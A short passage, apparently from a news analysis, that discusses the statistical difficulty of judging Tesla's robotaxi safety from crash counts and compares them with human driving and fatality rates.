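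Such reports would take a long time to settle the question of safety. The group counts at least 14 crashes in 800,000 miles for Tesla's robotaxi service, or one every 57,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. Comparing this with human drivers is difficult because people often don't report minor bumps. Deaths are easier to compare, but US roads have only about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so even a car several times as deadly as the average human driver would probably go 800,000 miles without one.
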